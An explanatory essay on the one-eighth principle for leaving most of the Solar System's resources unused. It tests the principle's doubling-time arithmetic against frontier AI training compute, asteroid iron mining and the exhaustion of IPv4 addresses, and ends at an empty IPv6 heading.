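# The one-eighth principle and frontier AI compute: do early triggers designed for finite resources carry over?

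## Doubling times, finite stocks and computing power

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose the one-eighth principle, under which humanity would use no more than one-eighth of the Solar System's exploitable materials for as long as growth stays exponential. They chose one-eighth because it is only three doublings away from the whole. The computing power used for artificial intelligence ("compute") also grows exponentially, much faster than any mining industry, and governments and AI companies have begun to attach duties to amounts of it. Whether a warning level set three doublings short of a limit would work for AI compute depends on whether compute has the right kind of limit, how steadily it grows, and what anyone can get done in three doublings.

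### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every period of the same length. It then always takes the same time to double, called its doubling time. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) gives the doubling time in years as ln 2 / k, where k is the fractional growth per year, or roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage growth. World oil consumption grew by about 7% a year until the 1970s, so it doubled about every ten years.

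The rule of 70 is fine for oil and misleading for AI, where people usually state growth as a yearly factor ("fivefold a year"). For a yearly factor g the exact conversion is:

doubling time in months = 12 / log₂ g

The base-2 logarithm of 5 is about 2.32, so a quantity that grows fivefold a year doubles every 5.2 months. That happens to be the pace that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, gives for the compute used to train leading language models. (Fivefold growth is a 400% increase, and someone who put 400 into the rule of 70 would get about two months.)

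### The leeway formula

Meadows (1989), in a column on exponential growth, retells an old French riddle. A water lily doubles in size every day and would cover the whole pond in 30 days. The owner decides not to cut it back until it covers half the pond. That happens on the twenty-ninth day, which leaves one day before the pond is completely covered.

The lily covers a quarter of the pond on day 28 and an eighth on day 27, so an owner who acts at an eighth has three days left. On day 20 it covers about a thousandth of the pond, and few owners would worry about it.

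The general case needs one line of algebra. Suppose people have used a fraction f of a fixed stock, and their cumulative use (everything used so far, added up) doubles every T. After a time t they will have used f × 2^(t/T) of the stock. The stock runs out when that equals 1, so:

leeway = T × log₂(1/f)

With f at one-eighth, log₂ 8 is 3 and the leeway is three doubling times. At one-half it is one doubling time, and at one-sixteenth it is four. The formula fixes the number of doublings. How long they last depends entirely on T:

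| Yearly growth factor | Doubling time | Leeway from one-eighth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 10 years | 31 years |
| 1.49 | 1.7 years | 5.2 years |
| 2.5 | 9 months | 27 months |
| 5 | 5.2 months | 15.5 months |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 11 months |

There is a psychological reason to choose the trigger level in advance instead of trusting people to notice the growth. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that subjects grossly underestimated exponential growth in both numbers and graphs. Subjects did considerably better with decreasing series, though only about a quarter of them met the statistical norm in the numerical tasks.

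### When the formula holds

The formula needs a fixed total of known size, a steady growth rate and a measure of cumulative use. World oil in the early 1970s seemed to meet these conditions. Using the geophysicist M. King Hubbert's estimates, Bartlett put the total that the world would ever produce at 1,952 billion barrels, of which 261 billion (13.4%, a little over an eighth) had been extracted by 1972. Production had been doubling every 9.8 years since 1890. The formula gives 9.8 × log₂(1/0.134), or about 28 years, so the oil should have run out around 2000.

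It didn't, mainly because growth slowed in the 1970s. In Bartlett's tables, which cover a range of growth rates and are not a forecast, the remaining oil would last about 30 years if production kept growing at 7% a year and 101 years if it stayed at its 1970 level. Growth in American coal production had slowed earlier. Output grew by 6.69% a year from 1860 to 1910, then stayed roughly flat for sixty years while oil and gas met the new demand. If the earlier growth had continued, Bartlett calculated, the country's coal would have run out by about 1967 on the smaller estimate of the supply and by about 1990 on the larger.

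Errors in the estimated size of the stock matter less. NSTA's *exponential growth and doubling time*, a piece for science teachers, uses bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. With three more bottles, they fill all four by two minutes past noon, so quadrupling the resource adds only two doublings. Bartlett concludes from similar calculations that nobody needs an accurate estimate of a resource's size to say reliably how long it will last. That is reasonable when exhaustion is many doublings away, but less so for a trigger at one-eighth, which leaves only three. If the true stock is half the estimate, one of those three doublings has already gone.

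The condition about cumulative use is easier to miss, because statistics usually come as use per year. If an industry starts from nothing, uses 1 unit in its first decade and doubles its yearly use every decade, it uses 2, 4, 8 and 16 units in the next four decades, and the running total goes 1, 3, 7, 15, 31. The total triples in the second decade, then grows by factors of 2.33, 2.14 and 2.07. It comes close to doubling each decade, as yearly use does, only after several doublings at a steady rate. From then on, the industry uses about as much in each doubling period as in all its earlier history.

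Bartlett has a second formula that avoids the problem. If R is the amount remaining and r₀ is current yearly use, then:

time to exhaustion = (1/k) × ln(kR/r₀ + 1)

This formula needs no record of past use. R. T. Robiscoe had published it in 1973, as Bartlett later acknowledged. It reduces to the leeway formula when growth has been steady long enough for all past use to add up to r₀/k.

The two measures also grow at different rates for a while after the pace of growth changes, as it recently has in AI. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so additions now double about every nine months. The running total slows more gradually. If the sixfold pace had lasted a long time before the slowdown, the total would at first have kept doubling every 4.6 months, and its doubling time would then have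 lengthened slowly towards nine. Anyone who applied the doubling time of new sales to the total would have overestimated the leeway.

### Stock, flow and policy limit

Oil and ore are finite stocks. Their total is fixed, and using them permanently reduces what is left. Compute is a flow, measured in operations per second. The operations a chip performs today don't reduce the number it can perform tomorrow, and the operations it could have performed while idle can't be saved for later.

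The word "stock" can mislead when applied to computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes the chips sold so far as the "global stock of AI compute", and puts it at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit). Like a haulage firm's stock of lorries, it grows with purchases and shrinks as equipment wears out or goes obsolete, and training a model does not use it up. Three doublings would take an eighth of this stock to the full amount, but reaching that amount would not exhaust anything.

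A policy limit works differently. Suppose a treaty forbade any single training run above some number of operations. The arithmetic would carry over if f became the size of the largest run so far as a share of the permitted maximum, and T became the doubling time of the largest run. Nobody would need to know cumulative use, and the maximum would be known exactly because the treaty would state it. But the treaty's parties could revise the maximum, and nothing physical happens when a run reaches it. Three doublings of warning would only be warning that a rule is about to take effect. Whether reaching the limit matters depends on how well the limit tracks the danger.

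### What AI compute measures

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines it as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which computers store in a kind of scientific notation, as an integer scaled by an exponent. In practice, one FLOP is a single multiplication or addition. FLOP, a count of operations, is easily confused with FLOP/s, which measures speed in operations per second.

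A chip performs operations at a certain speed, so Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* measures chips in FLOP/s. A training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model also uses chips for every query, for as long as the model stays in service.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Epoch AI put the largest known training run as of mid-2026, for the language model Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would take about 58 days on 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without pause. The AI Act's wording, in the Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025), makes clear that training compute is cumulative. But the count restarts from zero with each new model, so it does not measure how much of a common pool has been used.

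Better methods, including better training data, also reduce the compute needed for a given capability over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes this algorithmic progress from hardware improvement, which lets a dollar buy more FLOP but doesn't change what each FLOP accomplishes. In the paper's example, with an algorithmic gain of threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. Other estimates are much higher, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a range from 3 to 60 times a year.

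Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, so a run with methods ten times as efficient counts as ten times as large. The essay's best guess for the gain is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows fiftyfold and doubles about every two months. The doubling time is 3.6 months at the low end of the interval and 1.5 months at the high end. Because efficiency rises, a trigger fixed in FLOP corresponds to a more capable model each year.

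Multiplying the two rates probably overstates the pace, though, because the gain in efficiency can vary with scale, as it does in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In one comparison the essay reports from that paper, the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from applying a few old ones at larger scale, in which case growth in training compute is partly driving the gain in efficiency. The total also leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments, as would any count of FLOP in final training runs. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.

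### Tripwires and caps

A tripwire is a level, set in advance, that is meant to trigger a stated response when crossed. A cap is a level that nobody may exceed. Elvis and Milligan use one-eighth as both, calling it a "tripwire" in one place and a "maximum limit" in another, but the leeway serves a different purpose in each case. An owner who caps the lily at an eighth of the pond keeps cutting it back to that line. The other seven-eighths are then a reserve in case the cutting fails, and if all goes well the lily never has the three days of growth it would need to fill the pond.

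An owner who treats an eighth as a tripwire calls for a weed-cutter on day 27. The lily keeps growing in the meantime, so the response has to fit within the remaining three days. Rearranging the leeway formula shows that, for a response that takes time L, the tripwire f should be no higher than 2^(−L/T), where T is the doubling time. If the weed-cutter needs four days to arrive, the owner should have called when the lily covered a sixteenth of the pond.

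## The one-eighth principle for the Solar System

Elvis, an astrophysicist at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, and Milligan, a philosopher at King's College London, propose leaving seven-eighths of the Solar System as wilderness, "off-limits to human development". In *Mars Environmental Protection*, a book chapter from the same year, Milligan and Elvis say the rule applies only while growth in space is exponential "and comparable to historical patterns on Earth". The rule is meant to secure a "breaking distance" (presumably braking) before people over-exploit what is there.

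### What the rule covers

Elvis and Milligan use "wilderness" to mean only places that people leave undeveloped. They don't claim that lifeless rock has value in itself, and their 2019 argument is the prudential one that later generations will need materials. Elvis seems to have changed his view since then. Scharping, in *Does Space Need Environmentalists?*, quotes him as wanting "places that we do not touch and have value for that reason", which the prudential argument doesn't require. Lindquist, in the 2022 dissertation *An Exploration of Environmental Values in Outer Space*, uses a stronger sense of "wilderness", in which Mars qualifies because it is natural, wild and free, and those properties themselves give people reasons to protect it.

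In the thin sense, the seven-eighths are only a reserve against running out, so people may open them to use once that danger has passed. Elvis and Milligan accept this and let the rule lapse if the economy becomes stable or if people acquire a reliable way to brake its growth.

"Exploitable" is harder to define. The Sun holds more than 99% of the Solar System's mass, so a limit of one-eighth of the total mass would not constrain mining, and the fraction has to apply to what people could mine. In an interview for Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?*, Elvis said that the first job is to work out how much that is. It isn't obvious whether to count the whole surface of Mars and the Moon, or the gas and metal-rich cores of the giant planets.

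### Four hundred years of iron

Elvis and Milligan's main example is the iron in the asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter, which totals about 10¹⁸ tonnes. They exclude the four largest asteroids (Ceres, Vesta, Pallas and Hygiea), which have about 60% of the belt's mass. That leaves roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ tonnes of iron, and an eighth of that is 5 × 10¹⁶ tonnes.

On the other side of the sum is world production of 2.2 billion tonnes a year, growing at 3.5%, roughly the rate at which iron use has grown since the industrial revolution. Adding up each year's production by integration gives:

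total mined after t years = (r₀/k) × (e^(kt) − 1)

Here r₀ is 2.2 billion tonnes and k is ln 1.035, or 0.0344. The total reaches 5 × 10¹⁶ tonnes when e^(kt) is about 782,000, which happens after 394 years. At 3.5% growth the doubling time is 20.1 years, so three more doublings take about 60 years, and the iron runs out in year 455. Including the four largest asteroids moves the one-eighth mark only to year 421, so the paper's "400 years" is right with or without them. The abstract's claim that an eighth of the belt's iron is more than a million times Earth's known reserves of iron ore is true only if those four are included. Without them, the multiple drops to about 600,000.

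Elvis told Scientific American that he had hoped for an answer of around 10,000 years.

Two of the inputs deserve a second look. The 2.2 billion tonnes appears to be the world's output of iron ore, which is only about 60% iron. Correcting for that would delay the one-eighth mark by about 15 years, hardly enough to matter. The starting point matters more. The sum begins at today's world production, as if all of it already came from the belt, where nobody has yet mined anything. If miners there started at a thousandth of present world output and grew at 3.5% a year, they would need about 200 years just to reach the level at which the 400-year clock starts. (A new industry might well grow faster than that at first.)

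### Errors in the stock and in the growth rate

A larger stock would delay the one-eighth mark only slightly, as with the bacteria and their extra bottles. If the belt held twice as much usable iron, the mark would come 20 years later.

Exponential growth also limits how long new territory can extend the supply. Elvis and Milligan estimate that the Kuiper Belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, holds ten times as much material as the asteroid belt. Since log₂ 10 is 3.3, a tenfold larger stock would last 3.3 more doublings, or 66 years. Their own figures imply a larger ratio. They put the asteroid belt at half a percent of Earth's mass, but the tonnage they give comes to about 0.05%, which would make the Kuiper Belt some 200 times as massive as the asteroid belt. Even a 200-fold larger stock would last fewer than eight more doublings, about 154 years, and that assumes the material is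 as useful as asteroid iron, when much of it is ice.

Errors in the growth rate are more serious. Keeping everything else in the iron example fixed and changing only the rate gives:

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Years until one-eighth | Leeway after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 657 | 105 years |
| 3% | 23.4 years | 454 | 70 years |
| 3.5% | 20.1 years | 394 | 60 years |
| 4% | 17.7 years | 349 | 53 years |
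| 5% | 14.2 years | 285 | 43 years |

An error of half a percentage point in the growth rate moves the one-eighth mark by 45 to 60 years, roughly as long as the entire leeway. Nobody can forecast growth over four centuries that precisely, so the date of the mark is close to guesswork.

That weakens the principle less than it might seem to. The trigger is an amount of iron, and people in the year 2400 could measure how much they had mined and how fast the total was growing without relying on predictions from 2019. A mistake about the stock would be more dangerous for them. Finding only half the expected iron would shift the 400-year forecast by just 5%, but it would leave them two doublings instead of three.

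### Why three doublings

Elvis and Milligan think people would need at least two doubling times to bring growth under control. They point to population growth and climate change, where attempts at control began late and have gone badly. With a 20-year doubling time, two doublings take 40 years. A trigger at one-half would therefore come too late, with only 20 years left, and a trigger at one-quarter would leave no margin. A trigger at one-eighth leaves 60 years, which is one doubling more than the minimum.

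They also have a reason not to set the trigger lower. A trigger at one-sixteenth or one-thirty-second would give more warning, but the forecast of exhaustion would then span four or five doublings and be too sensitive to errors in the growth rate. Using the table's rates, if growth could be anywhere from 3% to 4%, exhaustion would come 53 to 70 years after one-eighth, a range of 17 years, but 88 to 117 years after one-thirty-second, a range of 29 years.

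The wider range from one-thirty-second gives a planner who only wants enough time no reason to prefer one-eighth, because even its low end, 88 years, is longer than the high end of the range from one-eighth. But it is harder to persuade people to restrain themselves at an earlier trigger, because the danger is further off and harder to date.

The estimate of two doublings is a judgement, and a slightly odd one, because institutions presumably need about the same number of years to act whatever the growth rate.

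### One-eighth as a cap and as a tripwire

Elvis and Milligan describe one-eighth as both a "maximum limit" and a "tripwire", which lead to quite different results in the iron example. When miners reach one-eighth, they are extracting about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ tonnes a year, some 780,000 times today's output. A cap would require them to stop there, but nobody could close an industry of that size at once, so output would have to start falling earlier. If it fell to zero in a straight line over 40 years, the decline would have to start when miners had used about 7.4% of the iron. A cap at one-eighth therefore needs a separate tripwire below it.

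On the tripwire reading, the run-down starts when one-eighth of the iron has been used. The same 40-year decline would then take total use to about 21%, leaving most of the iron unused. If output instead keeps growing for two more doublings while people debate a response, and then levels off, half the iron will be gone and the other half will last only 29 years at the new level of output. Levelling off at one-quarter would leave 87 years' supply, and levelling off at one-eighth would leave about 200.

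These figures raise a problem with one of the conditions under which the rule lapses, because a stable economy can still consume an enormous amount of ore every year. For the remaining seven-eighths to be safe, people would have to extract little new material and live largely on what they had already mined. Recycling would help, but Scientific American points out that once the metal has been built into space habitats, the inhabitants may object to having their homes dismantled for scrap.

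In the same article, Elvis and Milligan lean towards the cap. They say that turning round an economy of that size in little more than half a century could be extremely difficult, and suggest that it might be wiser to put most of the Solar System off-limits from the start.

### Do people misjudge exponential growth?

Elvis and Milligan hold that people judge exponential growth so poorly that they tend not to recognise a resource's limits before the last three doublings.

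In classic experiments published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponential series by intuition, from numbers or graphs. The legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in one experiment, 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds were below a tenth.

Timmers and Wagenaar describe the pattern with a simple model. If a series multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it as though it multiplied by αe^(βb). For most people, β was about 0.20 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs, while α stayed near 1. In their example, an index runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 from 1971 to 1975. It multiplies by about 2.7 every year and reaches 22,026 in 1980. Someone with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 would multiply by 1.22 a year and predict about 400 for 1980. With the graph's β of 0.04, the prediction would be about 180.

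A longer record doesn't stop people from underestimating exponential growth, according to a follow-up study, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. Knowing about the bias doesn't stop them either. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% of subjects in one group and 91% in another expected other people to underestimate the growth in cases, but the subjects then underestimated it themselves.

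Later experiments have mostly confirmed the older results. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, who extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves when the data were noisy. People make a similar mistake about growth they have just lived through. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants in March 2020 guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

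*Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) reports an online experiment with university students outside science and engineering, in which 116 students saw growth as a rate and 111 saw it as a doubling time. The bias was much smaller with doubling times, which supports using a rule explained in doublings, as the one-eighth principle is.

So the premise is sound for unaided intuition but weaker for institutions. Timmers and Wagenaar gave their 35 subjects 30 seconds per problem and told them not to apply formal mathematical rules, whereas a body regulating asteroid mining would have the formula and ample time. Some of the apparent error may also be reasonable. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) notes that forecasters who flatten a trend often do so because they rationally expect most trends to end eventually. For oil in the 1970s, flattening the trend would have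 produced a better forecast than extrapolating it.

### An eighth of what?

Before anyone can enforce the rule, people have to agree on a unit. They could count by mass or by surface area, and they could apply the fraction to the whole Solar System or to each sector separately.

The choice can decide whether the rule protects anything. The asteroid belt has only about 4% of the Moon's mass. If regulators counted by mass and pooled the two, miners could consume every asteroid in the belt and still be well under an eighth. Counting by sector avoids this, but then a settlement on Mars could reach its limit while the rest of the Solar System was unused. Area suits planets better than asteroids, since a mine on Mars occupies part of the surface, while mining may consume an asteroid entirely. An eighth of the Martian surface is about 18 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of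 Russia.

Elvis and Milligan's answer is to allow trade-offs. Settlers who needed more than an eighth of Mars might get it in return for protecting a larger share of the asteroid belt or another valuable place. In the Mars chapter, Milligan and Elvis also propose special weighting for strategic resources such as uncollapsed lava tubes, because an eighth of these by area might include all the useful ones. These proposals are sensible, but people could bargain over every weight, and the one-eighth rule loses much of its simplicity once they can use more of one place by protecting more of another.

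The stock also changes as technology improves. Elvis told Scharping that perhaps a dozen near-Earth asteroids are worth mining with current or near-future technology, and an eighth of that is one and a half asteroids. The 5 × 10¹⁶ tonnes in the iron example is an eighth of everything that miners might reach in 400 years. A regulator who used that larger total would let miners use up all twelve asteroids.

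### Restricting use before anyone depends on it

Elvis argues for discussing the mark now, even if it is centuries away, because by the time the restriction is needed, companies and other vested interests may be making huge profits from the materials it would protect. At present, almost nobody would lose anything from a restriction. Milligan compares the Solar System to North America, whose land and riches also looked inexhaustible to people in the nineteenth century.

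Scharping's article describes a shorter-term version of the same concern. Whoever reaches a resource first can take the best sites and set the precedent for everyone else, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty has few clear rules about what they may do there. However, Antonino Salmeri, a space lawyer whom Scharping interviewed, thinks open negotiation over needs, costs and rewards is much more likely to work than excluding people from particular areas. A fixed fraction could be a starting point for such negotiations, and Milligan describes it in similar terms.

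Elvis and Milligan deny that the principle is hostile to development. Universe Today's *Most of the Solar System Should be a Protected Wilderness* reports their view that a limit of one-eighth will hardly hold anyone back. That is true for the first few centuries, so agreement to the rule today is weak evidence that people would keep it once it began to restrict them.

### Objections

Few critics have addressed the principle directly in print. Most objections come from a handful of comments or from more general arguments about growth and space.

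Growth may taper by itself. The iron example needs output to rise 780,000-fold, and no industry's record makes such a rise look likely. Elvis and Milligan can reply that the rule is conditional, so if growth stops before anyone reaches an eighth, it restricts nobody. The rule is harder to apply when growth reaches an eighth but would later level off. Such growth can look exponential for a long time, and people who had reached the mark might disagree about whether the rule still applied to them.

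Substitutes for iron may appear. Scientific American recalls a prediction, which it dates to 1894, that horse manure would bury London's streets nine feet deep within about fifty years. Cars made that prediction irrelevant, and a forecast about iron four centuries from now could easily fail in the same way. But cars also created a dependence on oil. A substitute for iron would have to come from somewhere too, and if total demand for materials kept doubling, its supply would run down in the same way. Elvis and Milligan's broader claim that resources in space have limits therefore holds even if the 400-year forecast for iron is wrong.

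Mark Lupisella, a NASA engineer who has worked on environmental protection for other worlds, objects to putting a number on the policy. He likes the general posture and thinks it useful to give people something concrete, but doesn't believe anyone can make such specific claims on so large a scale. Milligan concedes much of this when he calls the principle a "conversation shaper" and says he would like to see how it compares with rival principles. One-eighth follows exactly from allowing three doublings, but the choice of three rests on a rough guess about how long it takes to stop.

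A more radical doubt is that the principle will never be needed. In Resilience's *Space Case* (2025), the physicist Tom Murphy strongly suspects that humans will never live in space, and guesses that people have demonstrated perhaps 0.1% of what living off Earth would require. Murphy doesn't discuss the one-eighth principle, and even if he is right, machines could in theory mine asteroids without settlers.

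The most direct criticism concerns motivation. In a conference abstract, *Half-Earth, the 1/8 Principle, & Ethics of Collective Restraint*, Johnson (2020) points out that the principle requires humanity as a whole to give up resources it could take, and that there are few encouraging historical examples of such restraint. Elvis and Milligan appeal to concern for future people, which generally weakens as those people become more remote. Johnson suggests that recognising intrinsic value in wilderness would strengthen the case, but notes that few people currently see such value in lifeless worlds.

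Milligan partly agrees. He told Scientific American that he would be surprised if people a century or two from now lived by today's rationales, but added that many great human projects have taken several generations. "We won't face the consequences, but somebody else will," he says in the Universe Today article. The people who adopt the rule give up almost nothing, and those who reach the one-eighth mark 400 years later will have to decide for themselves whether to obey it.

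## Internet addresses: a finite stock with triggers agreed in advance

Nobody has yet had to follow the one-eighth principle, but the people who run the Internet have already handed out almost all of a fixed stock under rules they agreed in advance. The stock was the roughly 4.3 billion addresses of version four of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), which most of the Internet still uses alongside its intended replacement.

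### Why the total is fixed

Computers send data over the Internet in small packets, each with a numerical address that machines along the way use to forward it. *Assigned Numbers* (Postel, 1981) describes an address of 32 binary digits, which allows 2³², or 4,294,967,296, addresses. A longer address would require changing the protocol, because every machine is built to read exactly 32 digits.

IPv4 addresses fall into 256 equal blocks of about 16.8 million each. The official list of these blocks is *IPv4 Address Space*, published by the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Of the 256, 35 have special purposes, such as private networks, which leaves 221 for the public Internet. IANA kept the central pool and gave blocks to five regional registries, which divided them among network operators.

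Unlike a tonne of iron, an address is not used up, and its holder can return or sell it. The finite stock was the pool of addresses that nobody yet held.

### When one-eighth had gone

Nobody set a trigger at one-eighth, and it is hard to say when allocations passed that mark. An eighth of the 256 blocks is 32, and Postel's list from September 1981 already has 43 whole blocks assigned. Many went to experiments, such as a packet radio network at Fort Bragg, which got 16.8 million addresses. Some of these assignments were short-lived, and the January 1983 edition of *Assigned numbers* marks several as old numbers, listed only while their networks moved to new ones.

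Networks then came in three sizes: class A with 16.8 million addresses, class B with 65,536 and class C with 256. *Internet Numbers* (Kirkpatrick, Stahl and Recker, 1990) lists 34 class A, 2,533 class B and 16,214 class C networks in July 1990. Together these held about 17% of all addresses, or 20% of the usable ones. Allocations had therefore passed one-eighth by then, and arguably nine years earlier. The central pool ran out in February 2011, so a trigger at one-eighth would have given at least twenty years' warning.

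The mid-1992 figures in *Guidelines for Management of IP Address Space* (Gerich, 1992) add up to about 31% of all addresses. On those counts, the total had been doubling every 2.3 years. A forecaster at the time who assumed that pace would continue would have expected the usable addresses to run out around the end of 1995.

Class B networks were going fastest, because many organisations needed more than 256 addresses but nowhere near 65,536. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Present Allocation Figures* reproduces the numbers from a 1993 Internet standard. In February 1992 a third of the class B networks had gone and the number allocated was doubling about once a year, so the standard's authors expected the rest to go within about 15 months. (The leeway formula gives 19.)

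The registries then changed how they gave out addresses. Under Gerich's plan, an organisation that needed 2,000 addresses would get eight adjacent class C networks (2,048 addresses), where it might previously have taken a whole class B. By January 1993 the number of class B networks had risen by only 30% in eleven months, which the standard attributed to the new plan. (The early counts don't fully agree, as Gerich's figure for class B networks allocated by mid-1992 is higher than the standard's figure for the following January.) As with oil in the 1970s, slower growth made the forecast wrong, but this time the slowdown was at least partly deliberate.

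### A reserve that registries later spent

Gerich's plan was also meant to keep part of the space free for a move to a new numbering system. The revised *Guidelines for Management of IP Address Space* (Gerich, 1993) repeats that the upper half of class A, blocks 64 to 127, would be "reserved indefinitely". Those blocks made up a quarter of all IPv4 addresses.

The reserve stayed intact for less than seven years. According to IANA's list, block 64 went to ARIN, the North American registry, in July 1999. By February 2011 the registries had received every usable block in the reserve, including three of the last five blocks in the central pool. Gerich had promised only to delay depletion, and giving addresses to networks that needed them was not improper. But the registries used the reserve to keep the old system growing, although it was meant to ease the move to a new one.

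### The rule for the last five blocks

In 2007, the registries began to plan for the end of the central pool. They settled on the rule in ICANN's *Global Policy for the Allocation of the Remaining IPv4 Address Space* (2009). IANA, which ICANN oversees, set aside one block for each of the five registries and went on allocating the others as before. The trigger was the first request that would empty the unreserved pool or that the pool couldn't meet. IANA would then give the requesting registry whatever was left in the unreserved pool and give each registry its reserved block.

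ICANN's board ratified the policy on 6 March 2009. According to the Address Supporting Organization's *Global Policy for the Allocation of the Remaining IPv4 Address Space* (2009), 32 blocks were then left. These happened to be one-eighth of the original 256, but they were what remained after seven-eighths of the space had gone.

Those 32 blocks ran out faster than recent use suggested. IANA handed out nine blocks in 2008 and eight in 2009, a pace at which 32 would have lasted nearly four years, but it handed out 19 in 2010. The dates alone don't show whether the increase was ordinary demand or a rush for the last blocks. In January 2011 APNIC, the registry for Asia and the Pacific, took the last two unreserved blocks, which triggered the rule. Vegoda (2011), in *Five /8s allocated to RIRs*, announced on 3 February that each registry had received its final block and that none remained.

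When the rule took effect, 216 of the 221 usable blocks had gone, or about 98%. The number of doublings left was:

log₂(221/216) ≈ 0.033

That is a thirtieth of a doubling. The allocated total grew by 9.7% in 2010, a rate that doubles it in 7.5 years, so the leeway was three months. A trigger at one-eighth leaves three doublings, about ninety times as many.

A bigger reserve would have made little difference. The draft reproduced in RIPE's *Global Policy for the Allocation of the Remaining IPv4 Address Space* (2007) would have had IANA reserve five blocks for each registry, 25 in all. On IANA's dates, it would have taken effect in January 2010, a year earlier, with enough blocks left for about 16 months at that year's pace.

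The registries acted promptly when the trigger was reached. This was easy because IANA held the whole pool and could count it exactly, and because the response was a single administrative act that gave every registry the same amount. The registries did not keep Gerich's reserve, which would have meant refusing addresses to growing networks year after year.

### How the regions ran down their pools

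Each registry then managed its own pool. The table combines the timeline in *IPv4 exhaustion* with the balances in APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026), an annual review by the registry's chief scientist, Geoff Huston.

| Registry | Region | What happened | Available at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APNIC | Asia and the Pacific | Began rationing its last block in April 2011 | 3.1 million |
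| RIPE NCC | Europe and the Middle East | Last-block rules from September 2012; ran out in November 2019 | 1,536 |
| LACNIC | Latin America and the Caribbean | Ran out in June 2014 | 2,304 |
| ARIN | North America | Ran out in September 2015 | 66,560 |
| AFRINIC | Africa | Pool effectively depleted by the end of 2021 | 774,000 |

Under APNIC's rule for its last block, each network operator could have one allocation of 1,024 addresses, and the block held enough for 16,384 such allocations. APNIC had received eight blocks from IANA in 2010, and at that rate the last one would have lasted six or seven weeks. Nearly fifteen years later, APNIC still had some addresses to give out, partly because others had been returned. The limit let newcomers keep getting addresses, but 1,024 are far too few for an operator that wants to connect millions of customers directly.

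The registries also agreed on a trigger for reusing returned addresses. ICANN (2011) describes a proposal for IANA to collect these addresses and begin distributing them once any registry had less than half of its last block left. IANA's *IPv4 Recovered Address Space* records that ICANN ratified the policy in May 2012 and that IANA made allocations under it in May 2014. This trigger also worked, though the amounts allocated were small.

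### Sharing and resale

Address sharing did far more than rationing to stretch the supply. A network address translator, such as the one in a home router, lets many devices use one public address. It rewrites outgoing packets so they appear to come from that address, and uses a 16-bit number attached to each connection to return replies to the right device. Huston estimated in APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) that each address served about seven devices on average. His January 2026 review gives a figure of ten, with 30 billion devices sharing 3 billion addresses.

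A device that shares an address through a translator can open a connection to a server but can't easily receive one from an unfamiliar machine, so services that depend on direct contact between users' machines have largely disappeared from the public Internet. Huston also warns that translators can't make the addresses last forever, and thinks the network may break up into separate parts as it keeps growing.

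Operators that need more addresses can buy them. APNIC counts about 342 million addresses transferred between holders since 2012, four times as many as the last five central blocks contained, although some of those addresses changed hands more than once. *What happened to IP Addresses in 2024?* (Huston, 2025) reports that the price doubled during 2021, peaked at the start of 2022 and then fell by 35% over the next three years. CircleID's *The Internet's Address Crisis* puts the average at $22 per address in late 2025, with some sales as low as $9. At $22, the 1,024 addresses in APNIC's ration would cost about $22,500. The falling price suggests that the shortage is not getting worse.

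The system also had more spare addresses than the central count suggested. In 2010, as the pool was emptying, about 900 million addresses that organisations already held were not visible in the Internet's routing system. That was nearly a third of all assigned addresses, and more than ten times the number in the last five blocks. The share had fallen to 16% by the end of 2025, but Huston doubts that the market caused much of the fall. The share dropped sharply in 2021, when a network began announcing addresses that belonged to the US Department of Defense, and in December 2024, when Amazon announced a large holding.

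Sixteen blocks of addresses have been labelled "future use" since 1981 and are still unreleased. Engineers have proposed releasing them several times, but the proposals lapsed, mainly because changing the world's equipment to accept those addresses would have taken a lot of work and delayed the shortage only briefly. At the 2010 pace, the sixteen blocks would have lasted ten months.

### The slow move to IPv6

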